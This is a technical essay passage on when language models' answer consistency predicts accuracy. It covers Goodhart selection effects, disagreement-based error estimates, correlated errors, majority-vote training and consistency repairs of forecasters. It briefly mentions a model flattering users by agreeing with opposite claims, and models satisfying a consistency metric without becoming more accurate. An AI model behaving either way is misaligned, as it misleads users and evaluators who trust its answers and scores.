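The error may also depend on accuracy. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence. With covariance $c$ between $G$ and $\varepsilon$, the factor becomes

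$$\lambda = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(G) + c}{\mathrm{Var}(G) + \mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon) + 2c}.$$

They assume that the goal varies more than the error, which guarantees that $\lambda$ is positive. This may not hold for a set of candidate models. Suppose the models have similar accuracy, and developers have worked hardest on the consistency of the least accurate ones. With $\mathrm{Var}(G) = 1$, $\mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon) = 4$ and $c = -1.5$, $\lambda$ is −0.25, so a model that scores 10 points higher on consistency is predicted to score 2.5 points lower on accuracy.

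As long as the errors are normal and independent, it pays to choose from more candidates. Suppose accuracy and error each have a standard deviation of 5 points:

| Number of candidates | Winner's expected lead over the average in consistency | Expected lead in accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 10.9 points | 5.4 points |
| 100 | 17.7 points | 8.9 points |
| 1,000 | 22.9 points | 11.5 points |

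With stricter selection, accuracy improves but falls further short of the score. The score also gets worse at ranking the models at the top. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved that the correlation between the score $M$ and the goal $G$ among the selected candidates falls to zero as selection gets stricter, though extremely slowly. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case "benign" because the goal keeps improving even as the correlation disappears.

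### When harder selection backfires

The result changes if very large errors are common enough. Suppose the goal $G$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the evaluator keeps only candidates whose score exceeds a threshold $m$ greater than 1. A perfect candidate ($G = 1$) needs an error above $m - 1$ to pass, and a worthless one ($G = 0$) needs an error above $m$. How much accuracy a high score implies depends on how much more likely the perfect candidate is to pass.

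With normally distributed errors, the perfect candidate's advantage grows without limit as the threshold rises, because each extra bit of luck is less likely than the last. With exponentially distributed errors, the advantage stays constant. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that the average goal value among the selected candidates then levels off, so raising the threshold further neither helps nor hurts.

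In a power law, the probability of an error larger than $x$ is proportional to $x^{-(\beta - 1)}$, which falls much more slowly. The perfect candidate's advantage is now

$$\left(\frac{m}{m-1}\right)^{\beta - 1}.$$

For $\beta = 3.5$, one of the values El-Mhamdi and Hoang use, a perfect candidate is 5.7 times as likely to pass as a worthless one at $m = 2$, but only 1.27 times as likely at $m = 11$ and 1.03 times at $m = 101$. A score of 101 is almost all error, and a candidate can have a large error whatever its goal value. The average goal among those who pass is 0.64 at $m = 2$ and 0.52 at $m = 11$. As $m$ grows, it approaches 0.5, the average from choosing at random, so the improvement from moderate selection is lost under extreme selection.

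A high overall correlation between $M$ and $G$ gives limited protection against this kind of error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a rule of thumb: if the correlation over all candidates is $\rho$, selecting a smaller share than $\sqrt{\rho^{-2} - 1}$ can be counterproductive. For a correlation of 0.99, that means selecting at least the top 14%. Safely selecting only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

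A high score implies even less accuracy if the least accurate candidates produce the largest errors. Majka and El-Mhamdi analyze an example in which a low goal makes a large error more likely. The average goal among the selected candidates falls to its minimum, so the evaluator would do better to choose at random. In their example, the fall is faster when the error has a lighter tail, because a given high score then requires a still lower goal. The evaluator therefore needs to know which candidates produce the largest errors as well as how heavy the tail is.

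### What changes when the score stops at 100%

Consistency and accuracy both lie between 0% and 100%, so results about infinitely high thresholds don't apply directly. The cap also makes the error depend on accuracy, since scores can overstate accuracy by more for less accurate models. The score of a model with 95% accuracy can be at most 5 points too high, while the score of a model with 40% accuracy can be up to 60 points too high.

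For example, suppose an evaluator tests 100 models. Twenty of them are 95% accurate, and two of those twenty get a perfect consistency score. Another five give the same answer to everything, which makes them perfectly consistent and 50% accurate. No other model gets a perfect score. The seven models at the top have an average accuracy of 63%, so the evaluator would do better to pick one of the other eighteen accurate models, whose consistency scores may be 97% or 98%. A straight line fitted to ordinary scores would not predict this drop in accuracy, so a regressional problem becomes an extremal one. The evaluator should estimate accuracy at 100% consistency from models that score 100%.

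A cap on the score also produces ties. In Ding's data, GPT-4.1 agreed with its own majority answer on GPQA 89% of the time on average, so most questions scored near the maximum. The rank correlation between agreement and a correct majority answer was only 0.20, compared with 0.35 for GPT-4.1 mini on the same questions.

Heavy tails can return if the goal is something other than accuracy. If an evaluator cares about money lost through wrong answers, one mistake may cost any amount, which a score capped at 100% can't reflect. El-Mhamdi and Hoang point out that when a measure has no long upper tail, a very large gap between it and the goal comes mostly from a very bad value of the goal. They call this discussion speculative because their theorems assume that the gap is independent of the goal, which probably isn't true here.

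### Disagreement as an estimate of error

So far the evaluator has needed labels to learn how consistency relates to accuracy, but one result seems to make them unnecessary. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of image classifiers with the same architecture on the same data, varying only random details such as the initial weights, and measured how often the two disagreed on new, unlabeled images. The disagreement rate was close to the error rate. In one set of experiments, networks that differed only in their initial weights disagreed on 30.7% of images and misclassified 33.7%.

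This is surprising because two networks trained on the same data could easily have made the same mistakes and hardly disagreed. Jiang and colleagues proved that the disagreement rate equals the error rate, on average over training runs, if the networks are calibrated as a group, meaning that when a fraction $a$ of the networks gives an answer, that answer is right a fraction $a$ of the time.

The proof for yes-or-no questions is short. Take all the questions to which a fraction $a$ of the networks answers "yes". Two randomly chosen networks disagree on such a question with probability $2a(1-a)$. By calibration, "yes" is right on a fraction $a$ of these questions, where a random network errs with probability $1-a$. On the remaining fraction $1-a$, it errs with probability $a$. The total error rate is

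$$a(1-a) + (1-a)a = 2a(1-a),$$

the same as the disagreement rate. If calibration is imperfect, the gap between the two rates is at most the calibration error, suitably defined.

The theorem also covers two samples from a single calibrated model, so it applies to language models. Suppose a model splits its answers 60–40 on each of a set of yes-or-no questions, so that two samples disagree 48% of the time. If the favored answer is right on 60% of the questions, a single sample is also wrong 48% of the time. If the favored answer is right on only 30% of them, a single sample is wrong 54% of the time, but the disagreement rate is still 48%.

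Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the argument is circular. Checking whether the networks are calibrated on a new dataset requires labels, and anyone who has labels can measure the error directly. They also show that the disagreement rate is the model's own prediction of its error, so assuming calibration comes close to assuming the conclusion. Jiang and colleagues accept the need for labels as a caveat, but think calibration may be a safe assumption when the new data resemble the training data.

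Kirsch and Gal tested that assumption with 25 networks trained on a standard set of small images. Calibration got worse as the networks disagreed more, even on images like those in training, and it was worse still on images from a different source. Error still rose almost linearly with disagreement, but calibration doesn't fully explain this relationship. Without a fuller explanation, it's hard to know where the relationship will stop holding.

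The method clearly failed for GPT-4.1 on GPQA. The model's samples agreed with the majority answer 89% of the time on average, which implies that two samples agree at least about 79% of the time. The method would therefore estimate an error rate of about 21% or less, but the majority answer was wrong 52% of the time.

### Errors that models share

The agreement formula has the same weakness when it compares different models instead of repeated samples from one model. It assumes independent samples, but models trained on similar text may make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which covers hundreds of models, reports that two models often choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. The overlap is larger for models from the same developer or with the same architecture, and also for more accurate models.

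*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when several models failed a question, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. In Ding's smaller comparison across companies, GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same wrong answer to 10 of the 15 GPQA questions they both missed. Their separate preferences for particular options would account for only about 5 matches.

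A formula in Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separates the effect of error rates from the effect of correlation. Let two models accept false claims at rates $e_1$ and $e_2$, and let $r$ be the correlation between these errors. The probability that both accept a false claim is

$$e_1 e_2 + r\sqrt{e_1(1-e_1)\,e_2(1-e_2)}.$$

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept the same false claim 4% of the time. That rate rises to 9.8% if their errors have a correlation of 0.36, and to 8.2% if the correlation is 0.26. Gorbett and colleagues measured these average correlations among 15 open-weight models, using probes that read the models' activations. The higher one is for pairs from the same family and the lower one is for pairs from different families. In their data, choosing models from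 different families lowered the rate of shared false acceptance from 9.8% to 8.9% with one type of probe but raised it from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. Using a more accurate model would usually help more than using a less related one.

Pairs of claims of which exactly one is true can also reveal shared errors without labels. If two models both accept both claims, they must share an error. On three datasets, 8–37% of what two models jointly accepted was false, but such contradictions could prove only 2–11%. The check could not detect most of the rest, because models often accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, which is consistent.

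Agreement between models can still be useful. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that consensus across models can choose correct solutions better than process reward models, which grade reasoning step by step. Its analysis predicts that this result depends on how weakly the models' errors are correlated. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that the most informative panels of model judges mixed frontier and open-weight models. It also found that more accurate judges don't necessarily make more independent errors, so the evaluator has to measure the correlation for the specific models and questions being evaluated.

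### Wrong votes that cancel out in training

Shared errors also matter in training, though differently. Majority-vote training, as in TTRL, rewards a model for giving its own most common answer. This often improves accuracy nearly as much as training with an answer key, even though one would expect a model whose most common answer is often wrong to learn many mistakes. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) explain this in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* by looking at many questions at once.

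In each training step, the rewarded answers to one question yield a gradient, which is a direction for changing the model's parameters. The training program adds up the gradients for a whole batch of questions and changes the parameters once. Let $u_{\text{vote}}$ be the combined update when the majority vote decides the rewards, and $u_{\text{key}}$ the update from the same answers when an answer key does. Wilson and colleagues split the voting update into two parts:

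$$u_{\text{vote}} = (1 - \beta)\,u_{\text{key}} + e_\perp.$$

Here $\beta$ is shrinkage, the missing part of the correct update, and it mostly makes the step smaller. The vector $e_\perp$ is misdirection, which moves the model in a direction perpendicular to the correct update, the one the answer key would give.

Whether misdirection matters depends on how the errors add up. Vectors that point in unrelated directions partly cancel, and the sum of $B$ of them grows only like $\sqrt{B}$. Vectors with a common direction add up like $B$. The correct gradients do share a direction, since improving on one mathematics problem tends to help with others. If the errors don't, the correct signal overwhelms them in a large enough batch, even when many of the labels are wrong. If the errors share a direction, the ratio of misdirection to correct signal approaches

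$$w\,\frac{s_e}{s_g}\sqrt{\frac{\rho_e}{\rho_g}},$$

and no batch is large enough to remove it. In this expression, $w$ is the share of questions with a wrong majority answer, $s_e$ and $s_g$ are the typical sizes of the errors and of the correct gradients, and $\rho_e$ and $\rho_g$ measure how well each of them line up across questions.

Wilson and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems with three of Alibaba's Qwen models and two of Meta's Llama models, ranging from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They compared updates by their cosine, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite ones. Because of sampling noise, even two updates from the answer key had cosines of only 0.37 to 0.84 when they came from different questions. After correcting for this noise, the cosine between the voting update and the correct update was between 0.997 and 1.013 on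 every model. The correction can push an estimate above 1, the maximum for a true cosine.

In the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the correct gradients aligned with each other dozens of times better than the voting errors did, and the errors aligned about as poorly as gradients from a random reward. In batches of 64 or more, a question's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it. The batch update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of the 76 questions with a wrong majority answer.

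The clearest test kept the number of wrong labels the same and changed only their pattern. Wilson and colleagues scored answers from Qwen3-1.7B-Base against the answer key, then flipped some of the rewards. They either chose the flips at random or applied one rule to every question, marking the longest correct answers wrong and the shortest wrong answers correct.

| Share of rewards flipped | Cosine with the correct update, random flips | Cosine with the correct update, shared rule |
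| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Random flips at a 20% rate make the expected update 40% smaller but don't change its direction. The same number of flips made by a shared rule ruins the direction, and at 30% the model starts moving away from the correct update. Majority voting on these answers gave wrong rewards 7.5% of the time and had a cosine of 0.997. A learned reward model, which applies its preferences to every question, had a slightly but measurably lower cosine of 0.982.

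These results describe single updates, but whole training runs produced different results. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base once with majority votes and once with the answer key, using the same questions in the same order. After 20 steps, the voting update still contained 98% of the answer-key update and pointed only 14 degrees away from it. But on 500 test problems, the accuracy of a majority vote over 64 samples rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with voting and to 84.5% with the answer key. Single-answer accuracy rose by 23.7 and 26.2 points, respectively. So voting mostly taught the model to give in one try the answer it would already have reached by majority vote, while the answer key taught it more that was new.

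Doubling the batch did not close the gap, as expected if misdirection within a batch was no longer the problem. The gap may remain because errors at different steps point slightly in the same direction. Their average cosine across steps was 0.03, compared with 0.001 for a random reward, and they accumulated somewhat faster than unrelated errors would. The labels also had to be fresh. Votes from the original, untrained model were almost as accurate as fresh ones, but at step 20 they produced only 63% of the correct update.

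The evidence has other limits. Only one model went through full training runs, which lasted just 26 steps, and Qwen models are known to improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness. The cosines compare raw gradients, which the usual training algorithm rescales before applying them. After step 15, the voting run's answers became much more random, a stage that Wilson and colleagues did not analyze, and longer runs of this kind can collapse. They expect voting to fail where the model makes the same mistake on many questions, as with common misconceptions, or where training keeps returning to the same questions. A consistency score can't show whether voting is failing, because agreement on a wrong answer raises it as much as agreement on a right one.

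### From a score to an estimate

An evaluator can turn agreement into an estimate of accuracy as follows.

1. **Label a random sample.** The questions should come from the domain where people will use the model. A sample of only the questions that were easy to grade would probably make the model look too good.

2. **Measure accuracy at each level of agreement.** Ask each question several times, and draw the answers independently. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found no detectable link between one model's errors on different questions when the draws were independent, but did find one when all the questions shared a random seed or a prompt with the same worked examples. With such a link, 300 questions hold less information than 300 independent ones.

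3. **Apply the results to the unlabeled questions.** The table gives an invented example with 300 labeled questions and ten samples for each.

| Samples giving the majority answer | Labeled questions | Majority answer correct | Share of unlabeled questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 120 | 102 (85%) | 50% |
| 7–9 | 100 | 65 (65%) | 30% |
| 6 or fewer | 80 | 32 (40%) | 20% |

The estimated accuracy on the unlabeled questions is $0.5 \times 85\% + 0.3 \times 65\% + 0.2 \times 40\% = 70\%$. Suppose that a new version of the model agrees with itself completely on 70% of the questions, with 20% in the middle group and 10% in the bottom one. Complete agreement has become 20 points more common, but the estimated accuracy rises by only 6.5 points, to 76.5%. This estimate also assumes that accuracy within each group is the same as before. That may not hold if the developer trained the new version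 to agree with itself, in which case the evaluator should label a new sample of its answers.

4. **Shrink the estimates.** If a group has only eight labeled questions and the model got all of them right, 100% is too optimistic. One simple correction is to add ten imaginary questions answered at the overall accuracy of 66%, which brings the estimate down to 81%. The number ten is a judgment call, and it matters less as real labels accumulate.

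To compare models, the evaluator needs labeled results from several of them. The slope of the best-fitting line of accuracy against consistency serves as $\lambda$. Suppose that across 20 models, the standard deviation is 8 points for consistency and 6 points for accuracy, and the correlation between them is 0.6. The slope is $0.6 \times 6/8 = 0.45$, so a 10-point lead in consistency predicts a 4.5-point lead in accuracy. But with only 20 models, the slope could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.75, which puts the predicted lead between 1.5 and 7.5 points. If the choice matters, it's better to use consistency to pick a shortlist and then label answers from the models on it.

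5. **Repeat this in each domain.** The relation between agreement and accuracy can change completely with the subject. In Gorbett and colleagues' experiments, less than 3% of what two models jointly accepted was false on a set of simple factual statements, compared with as much as 37% on harder material. They also trained a classifier to pick out shared errors. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.82 on the datasets it had learned from and only 0.64–0.66 on new ones. An evaluator who has measured that complete agreement means 85% accuracy on tax questions still doesn't know what it means on medical ones.

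## Testing whether making answers more consistent makes them more correct

Testing existing models on labeled questions can show how closely consistency and accuracy are correlated, but not what will happen when a developer changes a model to make its answers agree. In causal Goodhart, the correlation is real, but the change raises the consistency score without affecting accuracy.

The correlation between consistency and accuracy usually comes from common causes. A model that knows an answer tends to give it however the question is worded, so knowledge makes the model both right and consistent. Easy questions have a similar effect, since a model usually answers them consistently and correctly. Consistency and accuracy would therefore be correlated even if neither affected the other.

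Suppose a model answers 60% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly every time and picks a random answer to the rest each time. It is right on the 60% and on half of the rest, so its accuracy is 80%. If an evaluator asks every question twice, the model gives the same answer both times on the 60% and on half of the rest, so its consistency is also 80%. A model that answers 80% of the questions correctly every time and guesses on the rest scores 90% on both measures. Consistency therefore predicts accuracy perfectly among models that differ only in how many questions they always get right.

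A developer can raise the first model's consistency in two ways. Teaching it half of the answers it doesn't know raises both consistency and accuracy to 90%. Saving its first answer to each question and repeating it raises consistency to 100% but leaves accuracy at 80%.

Some edits do better than repeating the first guess. When a model gives conflicting answers to two versions of a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right, and forcing them to agree makes both right or both wrong. If a share $D$ of the pairs conflict, and the edit settles on the right answer in a share $s$ of those, average accuracy changes by

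$$D\left(s - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

If 20% of the pairs conflict and one answer in each conflicting pair is right, resolving the conflicts with a rule that picks the right answer 70% of the time raises accuracy by 4 percentage points. A coin flip leaves accuracy unchanged, and a rule that is right 40% of the time lowers it by 2 points. Consistency reaches 100% in all three cases, but accuracy improves only if the rule picks the right answer more often than chance.

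### Ten checks on forecasting models

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, studied whether more consistent forecasts are more accurate and whether making forecasts more consistent improves their accuracy. They tested four OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o1-mini and o1-preview), Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, most of them with and without written reasoning.

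One set contained 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold that resolved between May and mid-August 2024. For the other set, a language model wrote questions from news articles, and the researchers used 1,000 that resolved in July and August 2024. All the events took place after the models' training data ended. GPT-4o then combined the questions into logically related groups, and each forecaster gave a probability for every question in a group separately. Most forecasters answered 5,000 groups.

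The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster that always answers 50% scores 0.25.

In the table, $F$ is the forecast probability, and $\neg$, $\wedge$ and $\vee$ stand for "not", "and" and "or". The last two columns give the correlation between a forecaster's violations of the check and its Brier score. A positive number means that the less consistent forecasters were also less accurate.

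| Check | Rule | Market questions | News questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negation | $F(P) + F(\neg P) = 1$ | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | $F(P) = F(Q)$ if P and Q are equivalent | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | $F(P) \le F(Q)$ if P implies Q | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And-or | $F(P) + F(Q) = F(P \vee Q) + F(P \wedge Q)$ | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| And | $\max(F(P)+F(Q)-1,\,0) \le F(P \wedge Q) \le \min(F(P), F(Q))$ | 0.68 | 0.54 |
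| Or | $\max(F(P), F(Q)) \le F(P \vee Q) \le \min(1,\, F(P)+F(Q))$ | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| But | $F(P \vee Q) = F(P) + F(\neg P \wedge Q)$ | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | $F(P)\,F(Q \mid P) = F(P \wedge Q)$ | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Double conditional | $F(P)\,F(Q \mid P)\,F(R \mid P \wedge Q) = F(P \wedge Q \wedge R)$ | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | $F(P) = F(P \mid Q)F(Q) + F(P \mid \neg Q)(1 - F(Q))$ | 0.20 | −0.11 |
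| All ten combined | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

To put all ten checks on one scale, the researchers treated the forecasts as prices in a betting market and asked how much a trader could be sure of winning. Take an event with forecast $a$ and its opposite with forecast $b$. In this market, a trader who moves a price from $a$ to $p$ earns $\log p - \log a$ if the event happens and $\log(1-p) - \log(1-a)$ if it doesn't. The trader moves the two prices to $p$ and $1-p$, which are consistent, and earns in total

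$$\begin{aligned} &2\log p - \log a - \log(1-b) &&\text{if the event happens,}\\ &2\log(1-p) - \log(1-a) - \log b &&\text{if it doesn't.} \end{aligned}$$

The guaranteed profit is largest when these two amounts are equal, which gives

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \sqrt{\frac{a(1-b)}{(1-a)b}} \qquad\text{and a profit of}\qquad -2\log\left(\sqrt{a(1-b)} + \sqrt{(1-a)b}\right).$$

This profit is the arbitrage metric. If a forecaster gives 0.6 to both the event and its opposite, the trader moves both prices to 0.5 and earns 0.041 whatever happens. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 yield a profit of 0.010, which the researchers chose as the threshold for counting a violation. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 also have a sum that is 0.1 away from 1, but they yield 0.057 because the logarithm gives more weight to discrepancies near 0 and 1. At the 0.010 threshold, o1-mini, a reasoning model, violated the negation check on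 more than half of the pairs.

A second metric accounts for random noise by dividing the discrepancy by the noise expected from a forecaster that estimates each probability by running many simulations of the world. With this metric, the correlation for all ten checks combined rises to 0.85 on the market questions and 0.66 on the news questions.

Consistency was correlated with accuracy, but the strength of the correlation varied greatly by check. The two conditional checks tracked accuracy well on both sets of questions, while the correlation for negation was positive on one set and negative on the other. The researchers tested 15 combinations of model and prompt, and dropped those with Brier scores worse than 0.25 so that very poor forecasters wouldn't inflate the correlations. The correlations are also imprecise, since with 14 forecasters a measured correlation of 0.60 is compatible with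 true values from about 0.1 to 0.86.

Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that part of the correlation arises because better models are both more consistent and better at forecasting. They also correlated the Brier scores with the models' error rates on college-level questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test that involves no forecasting. The correlations were 0.55 for the market questions and 0.38 for the news questions, so general ability also predicts forecasting accuracy, though somewhat less well than the combined consistency score does. Adjusting for MMLU wouldn't remove the common cause, because one exam is only a rough measure of what a model knows. Finding out whether consistency itself helps requires an experiment that changes it.

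### What happened when researchers repaired the forecasts

The trader's final prices are a consistent set of forecasts, so Paleka and colleagues used them to build a new forecaster, which they named ArbitrageForecaster. It answers a question in three steps:

1. Generate related questions, such as the opposite of the original.
2. Ask the underlying model for the probability of each.
3. Compute the trader's prices and return the one for the original question.

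With the negation check, this amounts to averaging two estimates of the same probability, $a$ and $1-b$, on the scale of log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$.

A single round doesn't make the forecaster fully consistent, because each question is repaired using a different set of related questions. Suppose the model gives 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a paraphrase, and 0.7 to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. The repaired forecasts for the first two are about 0.55 and 0.65, which still disagree. The researchers therefore fed the procedure its own output for up to four rounds. They proved that the violations shrink to zero if the forecasts settle on values strictly between 0 and 1 as the rounds continue, but the proof doesn't address accuracy.

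Repairing all ten checks would have taken 49 model calls per question for one round. Four rounds would have taken $49^4$, or 5.8 million, calls and cost about $2,500 per question. The experiment therefore used only three checks, with GPT-4o-mini as the underlying model. For expected evidence, each of the four rounds used a new related question. The table gives the results on the news questions.

| Repaired check | Average violation of that check | Average violation, all ten checks | Brier score |
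| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 0.036 → 0.004 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 0.013 → 0.002 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Negation and paraphrase | 0.036 → 0.003 and 0.013 → 0.001 | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| Expected evidence | 0.015 → 0.007 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Every repair reduced violations of the check it targeted. The negation repair removed almost 90% of the violation but made the forecasts less accurate. It also worsened results on checks it didn't target. The share of "and" groups with a violation rose from 20% to 65%, and the average violation of the conditional check doubled. The paraphrase and expected-evidence repairs were followed by slightly better Brier scores, but the researchers concluded that neither accuracy nor results on the other checks improved reliably.

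The expected-evidence result is the most interesting of these because the researchers had predicted it. To forecast event P, the procedure also elicits forecasts for another event Q, and for P both if Q happens and if it doesn't. This draws on more of the model's knowledge relevant to P, so the improvement may come from considering Q, with the consistency arithmetic adding little. To test this, the researchers recommend a comparison with a model that works through the same related questions before answering, but whose answers aren't adjusted for consistency.

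In all four experiments, the double-conditional check, which nobody was repairing, improved or worsened along with accuracy, as measured by the Brier score. Four experiments on one small model can't establish a rule, but they suggest that evaluators could benefit from keeping some checks out of the optimization. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained on consistency could learn to satisfy the metric without forecasting better.

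### Why a coherent forecast can still be less accurate

These results seem to conflict with a theorem about forecasts. A set of forecasts is coherent if a single probability distribution could produce all of them. In 1974, the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti showed that under squared error, incoherent forecasts are always worse than some coherent alternative. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, proved it for every continuous proper scoring rule. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get the lowest expected penalty by reporting the probabilities they actually believe. The theorem has two parts:

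- For any incoherent forecast, some coherent forecast has a strictly lower total penalty in every possible outcome.
- For a coherent forecast, no other forecast does at least as well in every outcome.

Philosophers, notably James Joyce, have built on this result to argue that rational beliefs must obey the laws of probability. As *On Accuracy and Coherence with Infinite Opinion Sets* (2020) summarizes the argument, an incoherent believer could have been more accurate no matter how the world turned out. The version by Predd and colleagues assumes that the total penalty is the sum of separate penalties for each event, but *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) cites later proofs that don't need this assumption.

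A forecaster that gives 0.6 to both P and not-P illustrates what the theorem covers. The penalties in the table are squared errors.

| Forecasts for P and not-P | Total if P is true | Total if P is false | P alone, if true | P alone, if false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.02 | 1.62 | 0.01 | 0.81 |

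The proof can be pictured by plotting each pair of forecasts as a point on a square. The two possible outcomes are the corners (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the coherent forecasts lie on the straight line between them. The point on that line nearest to (0.6, 0.6) is (0.5, 0.5), at a squared distance of 0.02. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from (0.6, 0.6) to either corner is the squared distance from (0.5, 0.5) to that corner plus 0.02. Moving to the nearest coherent point therefore reduces the squared error by exactly 0.02 in both outcomes. For other proper scoring rules, Predd and colleagues replace the squared distance with a more general measure, and the penalty falls by at least the distance moved under that measure.

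The guarantee covers very few coherent forecasts. A coherent pair beats (0.6, 0.6) in both outcomes only if its forecast for P is between about 0.49 and 0.51. The forecasts 0.9 and 0.1 are just as coherent, but their total penalty is 1.62 if P is false, about three times that of the incoherent pair. Training a model until its forecasts add up to 1 doesn't ensure that they fall in that range.

The guarantee also applies only to the total penalty. Moving the forecast for P from 0.6 to 0.5 raises the penalty on P from 0.16 to 0.25 if P is true. Over many such questions, the repair improves the forecasts for P only if P happens less than 55% of the time.

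This probably explains the failed negation repair. The repair picks the coherent pair of forecasts with the largest guaranteed reduction in the logarithmic penalty, so the total penalty for each question and its opposite must have fallen in the first round. But the Brier score covered only the original questions, and it rose from 0.185 to 0.204 in that round. GPT-4o-mini was probably worse at forecasting the opposites, so averaging would improve those forecasts and worsen the original ones.

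Even when the guarantee applies, the improvement may be small. If the forecasts for a question and its opposite add up to $1 + g$, moving to the nearest coherent pair typically reduces total squared error by $g^2/2$. The GPT-5.1 forecaster that Yuan and colleagues tested had an average $g^2$ of 0.047, so the repair would lower its Brier score by about 0.012, averaged over the questions and their opposites. Once a forecaster is coherent, the theorem guarantees no further improvement. It also can't rank two coherent forecasters, because each does better than the other under some outcome.

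### The argument for training on consistency

In a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Pres and colleagues argue that developers should optimize for consistency anyway. Ordinary training grades each answer alone, which they say makes some failures nearly impossible to notice. Suppose one user asks a model to confirm that the food additive MSG is safe, another asks it to confirm that MSG is harmful, and the model agrees with both. Each reply may look acceptable by itself, so a grader would have to compare them to see that the model is agreeing with whatever the user says.

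They also argue that a relation between answers is often easier to specify than the answers themselves. A developer who teaches a model a new fact would have trouble listing all the fact's consequences, but can ask a language model whether two statements contradict each other. The same training procedure could then address flattery, sensitivity to wording and bias against groups of users. It could enforce consistency strictly, include it as one term in the training objective, or move the model toward the nearest consistent set of behaviors.

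For several of these aims, consistency is part of the goal. If a developer wants a model to treat users alike whatever their background, equal treatment is an improvement even when accuracy stays the same. Pres and colleagues similarly would value models that explain their own behavior reliably, even if those models were somewhat less accurate. Causal Goodhart becomes a problem when someone takes greater consistency as evidence that the answers are more often right.

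In the MSG example, a consistency reward is the same whether the model tells both users that MSG is safe or tells both that it is harmful. Pres and colleagues see consistency training as constraining abilities a model already has, so they hope to get the correct answer from what the model already knows. They concede that this training can produce overly cautious answers and may hurt tasks where flexibility helps. They also note that past attempts to build such structure into models often gained little compared with making the models larger. One of their examples, training a model to state how likely it is to be right, needs an outside source of correct answers.

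### Where the extra accuracy came from

Consistency training has raised accuracy in some recent experiments. The clearest case involves a model that was much better at mathematics in English than in other languages. In *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models*, Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2026) had the model translate 1,000 English grade-school problems, without their answers, into other languages. For each problem, they sampled 32 solutions per language and rewarded final answers that were common in a target distribution. They tried three targets: the model's answers in the same language, in English, and in all languages combined.

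The method, problems and amount of training were the same for all three, so the comparison is close to a controlled experiment. The table shows average accuracy on a multilingual mathematics test for two of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, one with 1.5 billion parameters and one with 7 billion.

| Rewarded agreement with | 1.5B model | 7B model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 33.1% | 44.2% |
| Answers in the same language | 38.7% | 48.8% |
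| Answers in English | 40.4% | 61.0% |
| Answers in all languages | 40.9% | 59.6% |

On the larger model, agreement with English added 16.8 points, compared with 4.6 for agreement within a language. The untrained 7B model solved 78.6% of the problems in English and 30.0% in Bengali, so when the two languages disagreed, the English answer was much more likely to be right, and $s$ in the formula above was well above one half. The English answers also had the advantage of coming from the original problems, while the others came from the model's imperfect translations.

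The model was not given correct answers during training, but information did move from its stronger language to its weaker ones, which limits what the method can teach. In the main experiment, which rewarded agreement with all languages combined, the 7B model gained 24.8 points in Bengali but only 3.2 in English. The 1.5B model got slightly worse in English, and the 7B model got slightly worse in Swahili.

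Training may have raised scores partly by fixing problems such as answers in the wrong format, rather than only by improving the model's mathematics. The untrained 7B model scored 54.8% in Thai but only 40.2% in Spanish, which would be surprising if the scores measured only reasoning. Such fixes could raise scores under any of the three targets, so the differences between targets are safer to rely on than the total gains.

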